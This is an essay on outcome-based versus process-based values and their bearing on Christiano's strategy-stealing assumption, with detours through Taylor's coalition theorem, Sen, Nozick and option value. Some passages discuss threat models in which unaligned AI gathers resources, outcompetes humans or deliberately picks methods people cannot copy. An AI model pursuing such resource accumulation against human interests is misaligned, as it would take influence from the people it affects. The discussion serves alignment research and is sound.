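# Outcome-based and process-based values, and the plan to gather resources now and choose ends later

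## The plan to gather influence now and choose ends later

Whether an outcome-based value is satisfied depends only on the state the world finally reaches, while a process-based value depends on how or when the world reaches that state, or on who brings it about. A person who wants malaria gone, and does not mind who ends it or when, holds an outcome-based value. A health worker who wants her own country to end it during her working life holds a process-based one. Most people hold both kinds, often about the same thing. The economist Amartya Sen drew a related distinction between a result considered alone and a result considered together with the choice that produced it.

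The difference between outcome-based and process-based values matters for a plan from AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend. Because nobody knows what humanity should want in the very long run, the plan is for people to use AI systems to gather money, technology, territory and security, hold on to them through an accumulation period, and decide afterwards what to use them for.

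The plan is usually stated as in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, a forum post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019). He supposes that unaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that people do not share, controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. One might hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources would then go, in expectation, to things humans like, but this is not obviously reasonable, because the AI can start working on its goal at once, while the humans disagree with one another and have not decided what they want. In a summary in the comments, Rohin Shah noted that aligned AI might therefore seem to need to be better than unaligned AI, since if it were only as good, the humans' indecision would still put them at a disadvantage.

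Christiano's answer is the strategy-stealing assumption, which says that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if humans can decide later what to do with it. The aligned AI uses the same method to find good strategies that the unaligned AI would have used, but on behalf of its users. The name comes from game theory and is misleading, because the aligned AI doesn't have to steal the opponent's strategy or even observe it.

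### Taylor's symmetry argument

The step from 99% of the resources now to 99% of the influence later rests on a theorem. Jessica Taylor, in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, describes a game in which each of *n* players submits an action and receives a share. The shares depend on the actions and on some feature of the environment, which the players may not know. No share is negative, and the shares add up to 1. The game is symmetric, so if players swap actions, they also swap shares.

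Suppose a coalition contains at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, for some whole number *k* greater than 1, and knows the policy (a probability distribution over actions) of the players outside it. Taylor proves that the coalition then has a policy that gives it at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the shares in expectation, whatever the environment is.

To prove this, let *k* = 100, so that the outsiders make up 1% of the players. The coalition splits into 99 groups, each as large as the group of outsiders, and each draws its actions independently from the distribution that the outsiders use. Nothing in the game then distinguishes the 100 groups, so they all have the same expected share. Since the shares sum to 1, the outsiders get at most 1% on average and the coalition gets the rest. The coalition does not need to be better organised than the outsiders, because each of its groups only has to coordinate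 within itself.

Minorities have no such guarantee. Taylor constructs a game in which everyone names one of *k* options and the players who named the most popular option split the prize. If a majority picks an option at random and all its members name it, they take nearly everything, because an outsider has only a one in *k* chance of guessing that option.

The theorem guarantees a large coalition only a share of the value roughly proportional to its size. One commenter pointed out that the bound is sharp, since in some games a coalition of almost two thirds of the players cannot secure more than half the value. Taylor's main reservation is about copying. In the real world, the right way to gain resources depends on an agent's circumstances, so "doing the same" has to mean using the same method to turn one's own circumstances into resources. She left open how anyone would interpret another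 agent's policy in that way.

More importantly here, the players receive only shares. A share counts the same however its holder got it, and the game does not represent players who would rather have earned it differently or sooner. The theorem is still true of players who care how or when they get their shares, but it covers only part of what they want.

### Why the influence has to be flexible

Christiano admits he has no clean argument that the result carries over from the game to the real world. His informal case starts from the idea that the long-run outcome depends on which outcomes are possible and how much weight different preferences carry in choosing among them. Decisions today barely change which outcomes are possible, because human choices shift the date of space settlement by decades, while astronomical events unfold over billions of years. Extinction aside, then, present decisions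 matter mostly by changing how much weight each preference carries, which depends largely on who has resources. Gathering resources is also the easiest kind of activity to copy, because an aligned AI can do exactly what an unaligned one does but put the money in a different bank account.

Undecided people can enter this contest only because general-purpose resources can serve whatever ends they later choose. An AI that wants paperclips can judge every factory by how many paperclips it will make. Humans have no comparable measure, and if they had to settle on one before competing, they would either lose time or commit themselves to a mistake.

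Taylor worked through a small case of this in an earlier post, *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf doesn't always require good priors*. (A convergent instrumental subgoal is something useful for almost any final goal, such as money.) In her example, the sun will turn either green or blue in ten years, nobody knows which, and each solar panel absorbs only one of the two colours. An AI is buying panels for a user who has not made up his mind. It can copy the mix that everyone else buys, so if 60% of all panels absorb green, it puts 60% of the user's budget into green panels and 40% into blue. The user then produces the same percentage of the world's energy under either sun. He might have done better with firmer beliefs, but his share does not shrink. Taylor thinks the same method extends to discount rates, which she treats as something like beliefs about which times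 matter.

In the comments under his post, Christiano similarly describes the aligned AI's job as getting into a good position and "then ask the user later". How much later is open, but Wei Dai, another commenter, quotes an earlier remark by Christiano that people would stop using a related interim scheme within perhaps a thousand years, before they had reached most of the universe's resources. Humans could also put off settling their differences. Christiano suggests that they might pool resources for a future lottery, and use the time before the draw to grow wiser and strike bargains while nobody knows who will win.

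Christiano's post is mostly a list of eleven ways the assumption could fail, and he does not predict that all will be well. He thinks the most important is that nobody learns to align AI, in which case humans cannot use the strategy "build a very smart AI" for their own ends. Others include drift in people's values, persuasion that works better for some values than for others, and threats. A group with 1% of the resources might threaten to destroy the world unless it receives half, and the holders of the other 99% have no way to copy that. Shah accepted the reasoning for a world that starts from a 99-to-1 split with alignment solved, but was puzzled about how the world would get there. In the scenarios he usually worries about, people fail to solve alignment, deploy the AI systems anyway, and the systems end up with most of the resources.

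Christiano thinks the assumption is not really true but is close enough to the truth that people can basically act on it and study the failures one at a time. His view is easier to accept on some readings of the assumption than on others.

### Two claims under one name

Wei Dai complained that people, himself included, were using "strategy-stealing assumption" for two different claims. The narrow claim, which Christiano gave as the definition, is that humans can obtain influence similar to what an unaligned AI could obtain. The wide claim adds that, given the nature of the universe and human values, having this influence leads to a good result. Christiano had used the wide claim himself when he explained the assumption's purpose. His example was an argument that, given the assumption, a certain AI "would result in an OK outcome", which does not follow from the narrow claim alone.

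In Dai's own example, a good future may require a civilisation to make some momentous decisions early, as measured by how much computation it has used rather than by time. The example draws on speculative work on bargaining with distant agents whom one can model but never contact. In such bargaining, learning certain things before committing oneself may weaken one's position. Humans who spent the accumulation period racing for resources could therefore keep their whole share and still make those decisions too late. Lukas Finnveden replied that computation as such should do no harm. For example, designing better cooling for computers teaches nobody anything about distant bargaining partners. If the race did teach something dangerous, people could commit in advance to leaving the bargaining to a new AI that had learned nothing from the race.

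The reply is fair, but it also shows how narrow Dai's example is. Delay does harm in his example by making the final state worse, so the example concerns only outcome-based values. Under process-based values, delay can do harm even when the final state is ideal.

A town might want a fair constitution and also want its present inhabitants to write it. Suppose it postpones the task, gathers its full share of resources, and two hundred years later adopts a fairer constitution than the original inhabitants would have written. The narrow claim holds here. The town has lost no influence, and everybody admires its constitution. But the town also wanted the original inhabitants to write it, which is now impossible because they are dead, and no amount of flexible influence can change that.

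So process-based values are relevant mainly to the wide claim. They are also relevant to the narrow claim when people's objections to a method, or their attachment to the present, stop them from gathering influence as fast as a rival does. This is the part of the problem that Christiano took up.

### "Other preferences"

The last item on Christiano's list, "Other preferences", is that people care about many things besides their influence over the distant future. Suppose the AI devotes its entire 1% to the future, while humans devote one tenth of their 99%, or 9.9%. The AI's share of the total devoted to the future is then 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9%, which Christiano rounds to 10%. The human share drops from 99% to about 91%.

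The humans in the example spent the other nine tenths on things they wanted, which the calculation leaves out because it counts only influence. The drop is therefore not entirely a loss, and whether the humans did badly depends on what they bought.

Christiano handles the case by setting aside near-term preferences and considering only what people want for the distant future. A group that cares less than average about the long term then counts as a smaller competitor. The AI gains a one-time advantage, after which strategy-stealing works as before, and the majority might even recover the advantage by taxing savers. In support, he cites an argument from his earlier essay *Why might the future be good?* that long-term preferences will dominate anyway. Patient investors earn higher returns and eventually own much of the wealth. People who care about the future may have more children to shape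 it. Over a thousand years, given efficient selection, preferences about what happens to oneself give way to preferences about what society looks like on the longest timescales.

The word "once" is accurate only if people set their tenth aside at the start and let it grow as fast as the AI's holdings, a condition the post does not state. If they spend nine tenths of their returns every year, the gap keeps widening. If, for illustration, the AI's holdings grew by 5% a year and the humans' by 0.5%, the AI's share would rise from 1% to roughly 45% after a century. The earlier essay's patient investors get rich this way, and a tax on savers would have to be ongoing to hold them back.

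Wei Dai called the restriction to long-term preferences "too glib". He argued that people might, on reflection, wish they had given the long term far more weight all along. In that case, much of their spending on other things would be a mistake by their own standards, and even a one-time advantage for the AI could make them lose a large part of the universe's potential value. An AI that defers to its user's present wishes would carry out that mistake. Elsewhere in the thread, Dai added that the claim that the advantage is one-time may fail for people whose values are not consistent over time. Christiano replied that he does worry about people who neither understand nor care about the long-term future, especially those who hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

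Dai is right that the weight people now give to the long term may be an error. But he and Christiano both sort preferences by whether they concern the near or the long term, and process-based values can concern either. Setting aside near-term preferences removes many process-based values, such as the town's wish to write its constitution now, but not all of them. Someone may want the inhabitants of other solar systems to govern themselves in the year 3000, or want human beings to have worked out for themselves by then what the whole enterprise was for. These are long-term preferences. A large share of the universe's resources may help satisfy them, but people could hold the full 99% and still see both wishes fail.

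Christiano finds scruples harder to accommodate than spending. People may object to certain ways of acquiring resources, and an agent without such objections could pull ahead. He concedes that if the objections are strong, strategy-stealing probably fails unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous. He also notes that humans are awkward to defend because they both hold the values and are among the things valued. He thinks storing people for later revival would work, but that most people would hate it. On balance he expects these complications to be small, because most of what people want in the short term is compatible with defending themselves and growing richer, but he says he is not confident of this.

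It is harder to estimate how much an agent would lose by refusing a method on moral grounds than by spending resources, because the loss depends on how much faster the forbidden method is, and nobody knows that. Dai suggested that the best way for an unaligned AI to gain resources might involve running great numbers of computations that suffer. The AI might even choose such a method deliberately, so that people with ordinary moral limits could not copy it. Christiano replied that it was not clear to him whether an AI could make that deliberate choice, and he did not address the first suggestion.

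### Carlsmith on whether good values can compete

Joe Carlsmith (2025), in the talk *Can goodness compete?*, treats failures of this type as central. He sets aside the technical problem of alignment and grants that biological human labour will be uncompetitive. Human values might still compete, since workers can act on someone else's values. When parents hire a security guard to protect their children, the guard supplies the labour and the parents supply the values. AI systems could similarly do the work while humans supply the values.

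The strategy-stealing assumption then amounts to the claim that agents with good values have no inherent disadvantage. Carlsmith's standard illustration is a utilitarian competing with an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. They act identically, fighting or bargaining as the situation requires, until the end, when the utilitarian creates happiness and the AI makes paperclips.

Carlsmith worries most about a rival that never reaches that end. Agents with "locust-like" values, as he calls them (he came to regret the name), want only to grow and to consume resources as fast as possible. One might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next 1% faster. The paperclip maker would refuse, since it has a use for the galaxy. Two agents that both regret the waste can agree to stop, but a locust doesn't regret it and so has no reason to make that bargain. How much harm this does depends on the physics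 of conflict in space. A commenter under the talk put the chance that defenders will have the advantage at perhaps 80%, and so estimated that unrestrained locusts would destroy about 20% of the value in expectation. Carlsmith says he often meets this confidence in defence, and he does not seem to share it.

Locusts are an extreme case, and several of his other cases are closer to Christiano's scruples. Good agents may refuse to lie, cheat or steal when their rivals are willing to do all three. The most competitive strategy may involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny, which some agents consider bad in themselves but a paperclip maker would not mind. Agents who reflect less may also move faster. The same commenter raised a race to launch space probes, which would put anyone who wanted to think first at a disadvantage. Such a race is a direct problem for the plan, because the accumulation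 period is meant to give agents time to think first.

Carlsmith concedes that his case is easier to make because he can choose the rival. A competitor with scruples or fragile dependants of its own would have no edge, so the assumption could hold against the rivals people actually face even though it fails against some that one can describe. But he does not think the assumption was designed with scruples in mind. After the talk, he said that it comes from "a broadly consequentialist tradition", in which everyone does the same thing and differs only in how they use their computers at the end. He added that it may be less obvious for people with other kinds of values. This is close to saying that the plan was made for outcome-based values, and that anyone with other values should check whether it fits them.

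When copying a strategy fails, both writers turn to restraining those who use it. Christiano notes that a large majority can stop a minority from using a bad strategy instead of matching it. Carlsmith believes that the best futures would need a good deal of this, at least against locust-like values, and he finds the means frightening: bans on creating certain kinds of agent, and enforced limits on reproduction, military power, technical progress or the settlement of space. If only the final state matters, the case for such controls depends on whether they would work and what else they might cause. For people who also care how the future is governed, the controls that protect their share may amount to a form of government they would refuse even if it worked.

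## Values about results and values about how results come about

Economists usually describe a choice by what the chooser ends up with. Amartya Sen argued in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) that this description often leaves out something the chooser cares about. In his simplest example, a guest arrives at a garden party and sees which chair is the most comfortable. She would be delighted if the host led her to it, but if the choice is hers, she sits in a worse one.

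In Sen's explanation, she ranks more than chairs. If only chairs counted, turning down the chair she likes best would look inconsistent. He called the end result by itself, here who sits where, the *culmination outcome*. The *comprehensive outcome* also includes the process of choice, such as who chose. Getting the good chair because the host offered it and getting it because she grabbed it are the same culmination outcome but different comprehensive outcomes. She ranks being offered the good chair first, taking the worse chair second, and grabbing the good chair last. She is still maximising, because she chooses the highest-ranked comprehensive outcome she can get.

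A fruit basket adds a complication. Someone who likes mangoes better than apples may refuse to take the last mango, yet be very pleased if another person presses it on her. To describe such cases, Sen attaches two labels to a person's preferences. The expression $x P_i^{j,S} y$ means that person *i* prefers *x* to *y* when person *j* does the choosing and *S* is the menu, the set of options from which *j* chooses. Suppose that the basket *S* holds one mango *m* and one apple *a*, that a fuller basket *T* holds a second mango as well, and that *h* is the host. The guest's preferences are then:

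- $a P_i^{i,S} m$: when she picks for herself from *S*, she would rather have the apple.
- $m P_i^{h,S} a$: when the host picks for her from *S*, she would rather have the mango.
- $m P_i^{i,T} a$: when she picks for herself from *T*, she would rather have the mango.

Her ranking of the two fruits reverses when the host chooses for her from the same basket (chooser dependence). It also reverses when she chooses for herself but the basket holds another mango (menu dependence).

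Menu dependence alone would not prove that she cares about the process, because she may just want somebody else to have a mango, which is a wish about the end result. But if this were her only concern, she would not be pleased when the host gave her the last one, since the others would still go without. Her menu dependence and her pleasure at being given the last mango are together hard to explain by end results.

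Sen also gives a more serious example, in which Dr. Chang has one dose of medicine and must decide who gets it. A doctor in that position might see clearly where the dose would do the most good and still wish that a colleague or a coin toss had settled it, with the same result, because then he would not be the one who had turned the other patients away.

In *Development as Freedom* (1999), Sen applied the distinction to a whole economy. People in a market decide for themselves where to work, what to make and what to buy. An authoritarian system might instead order each person to do exactly what she would have chosen, leaving her with the same job, income and goods. Sen thought she would still have good reason to prefer the market. This case is closest to the plan to gather resources now and choose ends later, because it compares two ways of running a society that leave everyone with the same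 holdings.

### Nozick on how people came to hold what they hold

The philosopher Robert Nozick drew a parallel distinction about justice in *Distributive Justice*, a chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Under what he called end-result principles, the justice of a distribution depends only on who has what, and any two distributions with the same profile are equally just. If I have ten and you have five, swapping our shares makes the distribution no more or less just. Under historical principles, justice also depends on how the distribution came about, because people's past actions can make them deserve or be entitled to different things.

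Nozick's own theory is historical. A distribution is just if it arose from a just starting point through just steps, such as voluntary exchange and gifts. He compares these steps with rules of inference, which lead from true premises only to true conclusions. The comparison fails in one important way. A conclusion is true if someone *could* have deduced it from true premises, even if no one did. But a just process that could have produced a distribution does not justify it unless the process actually took place. A thief's victims could have given him their property as presents, but he has no right to it because they didn't.

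People can accept that the history of a distribution matters without sharing Nozick's dislike of redistribution. He points out that most people consider it relevant whether a prisoner did something to deserve a smaller share. A socialist who believes that workers are entitled to the product of their labour would not be satisfied if the owners of capital held the workers' portion, even if the overall pattern of shares were right. Nozick thinks the socialist is wrong about who is entitled to what, but right to consider how the distribution came about.

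A principle can take account of more than one moment without being historical. A utilitarian may add up happiness over many years, or an egalitarian may give someone more now because he had less before. Nozick classes both with the end-result principles, since they depend on a series of snapshots but not on how one snapshot led to the next. His boundary therefore differs slightly from the one between outcome-based and process-based values. The utilitarian cares about past happiness as well as the final state. But because she does not mind when the happiness occurs or who brings it about, a happier future can make up for a poor beginning, whereas it would not remove the complaint of the thief's victims.

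Nozick's categories are also hard to keep apart, according to Schmidtz (2012) in *Nozick*, who counts at least three of them, and perhaps four, by the end of the discussion. For instance, a rule that distributed goods by IQ would need information about people that a list of holdings leaves out, but no information about what anyone had done.

The contrast between a profile and its history is useful for thinking about the strategy-stealing assumption. The share that Taylor's theorem guarantees a large coalition is a fact about the profile. On a historical principle, two coalitions that each hold 99% of the resources can be in quite different positions if one traded for its share and the other took it by force.

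### Four things a process-based value can depend on

Some process-based values concern the means used to reach a result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* gives the example of A, who can stop W from killing three people only by killing B. Fewer people would die if A killed B, but Nozick holds that A still may not do it, because B is not there for others to use, even to prevent worse violations of the right not to be killed.

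Other values concern the person who acts or chooses. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, Abe could prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises by breaking his own. According to common sense, he should keep his promise, even though two promises will then be broken instead of one. He has a responsibility for his own promises that he does not have for theirs.

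A value can also depend on a thing's history. A family may want the ring their grandmother wore and refuse an identical copy, even though the two rings differ only in their history.

The timing of an act can matter even when the kind of act and the person stay the same. A reviewer of *Consequentialism: New Directions, New Problems* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that a person is not supposed to kill now to prevent herself from killing later. The same person would commit the killings either way, so neither the kind of act nor the identity of the agent explains the prohibition. The reviewer cites the philosopher James Dreier, who concluded in 1993 that an account of what makes outcomes better must refer to both the agent and the agent's present moment.

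Many actual values depend on several of these at once. The town that wants its present inhabitants to write its constitution cares who writes it and, because people die, also has to care when. Nozick's rule against killing B concerns who acts as well as the means, because it restricts what A himself may do. If A objected only to killing as a method, whoever used it, he would want as few killings as possible and would kill B to prevent three other killings. Nozick called that position a "utilitarianism of rights" and rejected it.

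The sorting is useful because the accumulation period can go wrong in one of these respects but not others. A coalition might acquire everything through honest trade, which would satisfy people who care about the means, but take so long that everyone who wanted to play a part has died. Or it might move quickly and leave the decisions to the right people, but start with a fraud.

### Valuing a process for its effects

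The garden party example does not prove that anyone values a process for itself. Perhaps the guest avoids the good chair only to protect her reputation, in which case she will take it when nobody is looking. Sen lists reputation among her possible reasons, along with moral commitment and the habit of following convention.

Someone who values a process only for its effects holds an outcome-based value. Suppose a citizen wants elections solely because they remove bad governments. She should give them up for any arrangement that removes bad governments more reliably. The plan to gather influence first poses no special problem for her, because she only needs enough influence later to set up whatever works best. Another citizen may want people to govern themselves even if a wise administrator would make the same decisions. She would count the administrator's decades in office as a loss, however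 good his decisions were.

One can tell the two kinds of value apart by holding the effects fixed and asking whether the preference remains. Sen does this by supposing that the authoritarian system delivers the same goods. Nozick's experience machine, which would give its user any experience she liked, is a similar test. These tests work only to the extent that people accept the stipulation. Someone who prefers the market because an authority whose orders are harmless now could later give harmful ones is still worried about effects. Comparing two completed lives helps, because no future abuse is possible in either. A person who would still rather have lived the life she chose than an otherwise identical life under orders values the choosing itself.

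Most people probably have reasons of both kinds. They may want a jury trial both because juries catch errors and because they think fellow citizens should judge. The "process-based" supervision that the research organisation Ought recommends in machine learning is a different idea. It is a training method in which people check a system's reasoning steps instead of its final results.

### Writing the process into the outcome

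A critic could reply that the distinction depends on describing outcomes in too little detail. If the guest minds grabbing the chair, then "she sits in the good chair, having grabbed it" and "she sits in the good chair at the host's invitation" are different outcomes. She prefers the second, and we don't need a separate class of process-based values to explain why.

Moral philosophers call this move consequentializing, after consequentialism, the view that an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes Dreier's recipe for it, which is to take whatever features of an act are relevant according to a moral theory and build them into the consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence. If the ban is absolute, no amount of any other good can outweigh a broken promise. Portmore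 (2007), in *Consequentializing Moral Theories*, argues that the recipe works for every plausible theory. Outcomes can be described in enough detail for this, since according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy it is now standard to count everything that would be the case if the agent performed the act, including the act itself and its motive.

Abe's case shows that a fuller description of outcomes is not enough. Even if broken promises count as bad outcomes, two are worse than one, so Abe should still break his promise to prevent two others from being broken. To match common sense, the ranking has to be Abe's own and place his broken promise below two broken by others. Bert's ranking will be different. The ranking also has to depend on the time of action if it is to explain why someone must not kill now to prevent her own later killings. The redescription therefore removes process-based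 values only in name, because the ranking still has to specify who acts and when.

Brown asks how far one can go without such labels. In his model an outcome is an entire possible world, and a moral theory is a rule that marks the permissible worlds on each menu for each agent. A theory counts as consequentialist if the permissible worlds are always the ones that rank highest in exactly one complete ranking. Brown proves that a theory passes this test if and only if it meets three conditions:

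- *Agent neutrality*: the same menu has the same permissible worlds, whoever is choosing.
- *No moral dilemmas*: every menu contains at least one permissible world.
- *Dominance*: if *x* is right and *y* wrong on one menu, *y* is wrong on every menu that includes *x*.

Agent neutrality rules out chooser dependence, and dominance rules out menu dependence. If we treat "she gets the mango" and "she gets the apple" as worlds, the guest breaks both conditions. Other theories do too. Brown invents one on which an option is permissible if it contains at least 80% as much well-being as every alternative. An option worth 80 is then permissible alongside options worth 100 and 60. If an option worth 120 replaces the one worth 60, the option worth 80 becomes wrong, because it falls short of 96, which is 80% of 120. Menu dependence matters to anyone who plans to wait, since the accumulation period is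 supposed to add options.

One could let each agent have a separate ranking and say that everyone should maximise "the good relative to oneself", much as two runners in a race both aim to win. Brown finds that this no longer picks out a single thing called the good. The theory's verdicts never depend on how a world seen from my position compares with a world seen from yours, so one can change those comparisons freely, and many different rankings fit the theory equally well. He thinks it clearer to say that each person has a different thing to maximise. In the town's case, the founders want to have written the constitution themselves, and their successors may want the same for themselves, but fulfilling a successor's wish does not fulfil a founder's.

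### Why the relabelling costs so much

A critic will object that "she gets the mango" doesn't fully describe a world. In a complete description, taking a mango while another remains and taking the last mango are different events, so the guest never reversed her ranking. Sen replies that describing outcomes this way makes her consistent only because no choices could then count as inconsistent.

One of the usual conditions on rational choice, which economists call contraction consistency, illustrates his point. If a person chooses an option from a large menu, and the menu shrinks but keeps that option, she should still choose it. The guest violates this condition because she takes a mango when the basket has two, but takes the apple when only one mango is left. Once the critic has renamed the options, the condition no longer applies to her, because "a mango with another left behind" is not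 on the smaller menu. But if every option's name includes its menu, no option ever appears on two menus, so nobody can violate the condition. Even a person who chose fruit at random would satisfy it, so it can't be used to predict how anyone will choose.

Brown runs into the same difficulty. His model allows any agent to face any menu of worlds, including impossible ones, such as a choice never to have existed. He admits that if menus contained only worlds the agent could really choose, two agents' menus might never overlap, in which case agent neutrality would rule nothing out. If worlds also record what else was on offer, dominance seems to rule nothing out either, for the same reason. Only the condition against dilemmas would still exclude any theories, and almost any theory could count as consequentialist.

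A more careful critic could allow a new label only where there is good reason to care about what it records, so that "the last mango" counts as a separate option and "the mango nearest the window" does not. The conditions would then be real constraints again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar procedure, in which philosophers adjust their rankings of outcomes and their judgements about acts until the two fit together, rather than accepting whatever ranking yields the right verdicts. This is reasonable, but to decide which labels to allow, one must first decide which features of a process matter, so the question about process-based values must be answered before any relabelling.

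It also matters why someone wants to consequentialize. In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, Schroeder (2017) holds that whether people should recast a theory in this way is a more important question than whether they can. Some philosophers do it to show that the two sorts of theory differ only in notation, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. The encyclopedia's entry gives a reason to doubt this, since the method works in every direction. One can turn utilitarianism into a Kantian theory by declaring that an act respects humanity exactly when it produces the most happiness. Such a translation reveals little about what the original theory was for. Other philosophers have a practical aim. Seth Lazar, for example, recasts a theory of duties as a ranking of outcomes so that he can apply decision theory to it when the facts are uncertain. Someone could use the same method to weigh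 a lost opportunity to take part against a gain in resources.

### What no later choice can rewrite

Even if the critic is right that all values are about outcomes when the outcomes are described fully enough, this does not help the plan to choose ends later. The plan assumes that anyone with enough flexible influence at the end of the accumulation period can still bring about the outcome they want. This is plausible, at least in principle, if "outcome" means the state of the world from then on. But if it means the whole history of the world, it includes the accumulation period, which will already be over when they choose.

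Brown touches on this when he explains why some of his menus are unrealistic. A person can choose to stop existing, but she can't choose never to have existed, because by the time she chooses "it's already too late". Whenever someone makes a choice, all the histories still available share the actual past and differ only in what comes next.

Suppose the town's present inhabitants can write a fair constitution, while their successors, after two centuries of study, could write the same one or a fairer one. One citizen cares only about the text. Another also wants a fair text, but cares more that the present inhabitants write it.

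| History | Ranking by text alone | Ranking by text and author |
|---|---|---|
| The present inhabitants write a fair text | Joint second | First |
| The successors write a fairer text | First | Second |
| The successors write a fair text | Joint second | Third |

If the town waits, the history in the top row is no longer possible. The successors then choose between the other two and pick the fairer text, which both citizens also prefer. By any test available that day, the choice is correct. The loss occurred earlier, when the first option disappeared, and the successors couldn't detect it by examining the options that remained. The citizen who cares only about the text lost nothing, and for that citizen waiting was worth it.

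More resources can help make up for past wrongs. Nozick's theory includes a principle of rectification, under which those who gained from an injustice may owe something to its victims, though he leaves open how far back such claims reach and what descendants owe. A rich and well-meaning coalition that took people's property could later compensate them generously. Some would find that acceptable, but the coalition would still have taken the property without asking. On a historical principle, a holding is just only if every earlier step was. Influence gained by theft may be useful for as many ends as any other influence, but on this principle its holders are not entitled to use it.

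The argument does not show that people with process-based values should always act early. Someone may want humanity to deliberate for a long time before doing anything irreversible, for its own sake and not just because the answer will be better. A long accumulation period could be the process she values. If humanity rushed to a decision, later generations could not add the missing deliberation afterward.

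## What waiting gains and what it costs

Someone who expects to understand her own aims better later has a reason to keep her options open now, and economists have tried since the 1960s to say how strong that reason is. Tjalling Koopmans made an early attempt in *On Flexibility of Future Preference* (1962). In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, a volume from the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, he described that attempt as a way to express a present preference for flexibility in one's future preferences. The later choice might be between different goods, or between different ways of spreading the same goods over time.

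In the discussion at the meeting, Koopmans described a planner who builds machinery that can make many kinds of product. Specialised machinery would be cheaper if the planner already knew what the economy would produce. The planner gives up some satisfaction now to "leave open more doors in the future". Koopmans admitted that his speculations had not gone very far and that the idea was hard to formalise, but he thought the need for it was strong enough to justify more work.

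### What an open menu is worth

In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, David Kreps (1979) considers a person who chooses a menu now and one item from it later. This person finds a menu at least as good as any part of it, and may strictly prefer two menus combined to either one alone.

Suppose a diner is booking a restaurant for next week. If she knew that she would want fish, a restaurant serving fish and meat would be worth no more to her than one serving only fish. If she prefers the mixed restaurant to both of the specialised ones, she presumably doesn't know yet what she will want. Kreps proves that people whose choices among menus follow this pattern choose as if they were uncertain about their future tastes. (He needs one further condition, which is that options that add nothing to a menu also add nothing to a longer menu containing it.) The value of a menu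 *A* is then

$$V(A) = \sum_s p(s)\,\max_{x \in A} u(x,s)$$

where *s* is a taste the person may turn out to have, *p(s)* is its probability, and *u(x,s)* is the value of item *x* to someone with that taste. To work out *V(A)*, one finds the best item on the menu for each possible taste, multiplies its value by the probability of the taste, and adds up the results. An extra item either raises the best available value or leaves it alone, so a longer menu never counts against a person.

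The formula leaves out the process of choosing. The value of *x* depends on the taste *s*, but not on what else was on the menu, who picked *x*, or when. The formula therefore doesn't fit the guest who refuses the last mango, or Sen's worker who would rather choose her own job. Once her taste is known, a menu with only her favourite job has the same value as a menu of a thousand jobs that includes it. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen regarded Kreps's analysis as definitive where the concern is with outcomes only, which limits how much it can explain about people with process-based values.

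Another difficulty in inferring a person's beliefs from the formula is that models of this kind cannot separate tastes from beliefs about tastes, as Sadowski (2009) points out in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*. If we halve the probability of a taste and double every value that goes with it, its contribution to *V(A)* stays the same. So when someone gives up a lot to keep an option open, we can't tell whether she thinks she will probably want it, or thinks she probably won't but would value it enormously if she did. Sadowski proposes separating the two by observing how her choice of menu changes with the information she receives. People who want humanity to keep its options open might disagree in the same way, and we couldn't tell from their support for the plan.

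### Two ends and a good that will not keep

To apply the formula to the choice of ends, suppose a society has to decide whether to settle other planets or preserve them as they are, and each end is equally likely to prove right. If the society commits now, it gets 100 for choosing correctly and 20 for choosing wrongly, or 60 on average. If it waits until it knows the answer, it gets 100 for certain. Flexibility is therefore worth 40, the difference between keeping both ends open and committing to one.

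By waiting, the society may also lose a good worth *d* that it could have had only during that period. This might be an experience open only to people now alive, or their part in making the decision. Committing now is then worth 60 + *d*, so waiting is better only if *d* is below 40.

The threshold falls quickly under less generous assumptions:

| Assumption | Commit now, without *d* | Wait | Waiting wins only if *d* is below |
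|---|---|---|---|
| The wait reveals the right end | 60 | 100 | 40 |
| One end is already 90% likely to be right | 92 | 100 | 8 |
| The society chooses correctly after the wait three times in four | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| There is a 10% chance of losing everything during the wait | 60 | 90 | 30 |
| The wait teaches nothing | 60 | 60 | 0 |

These deductions can combine. If the society has a 10% chance of losing everything and otherwise chooses correctly three times in four, waiting is worth 72, and *d* has to be below 12. Flexibility may require another deduction, because resources that suit either end, like Koopmans's flexible machinery, may serve each end less well than specialised ones. All of this assumes that the people who choose later still judge by standards the society would accept on reflection.

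The case for waiting is stronger if people value taking part in a project only when the project was right. A founder who wants to have settled the right planets, for example, may care much less about having settled the wrong ones. A society that commits now then has only an even chance of getting *d*, so *d* must be worth 80 to justify the risk.

### Decisions that cannot be undone

Environmental economists found a similar gain from waiting when they asked whether to develop wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a wilderness that can't be restored after development and whose future benefits are uncertain. If people may learn more about those benefits, preservation is worth more than it would be if they ignored that possibility. Arrow and Fisher called the difference quasi-option value, and Claude Henry reached a similar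 conclusion in the same year. Quasi-option value doesn't depend on risk aversion, so even someone who cares only about average outcomes should count it.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that developing a valley will bring 50 over the long run, plus another 10 if it is done this year instead of next. Left wild, the valley will turn out to be worth either 80 or 10, with equal chances, and the agency in charge will know which by next year. If the agency ignores the fact that it will learn this, it will compare the wild valley's average of 45 with the 50 from development, expect to develop next year anyway, and so develop now to get the extra 10. If it takes the learning into account, it can wait a year, then keep the valley wild if that proves to be worth 80 and otherwise develop it for 50. Waiting then brings 65 on average, compared with 60 from developing now. The quasi-option value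 is 15, the difference between that 65 and the 50 that waiting would bring if the agency learned nothing.

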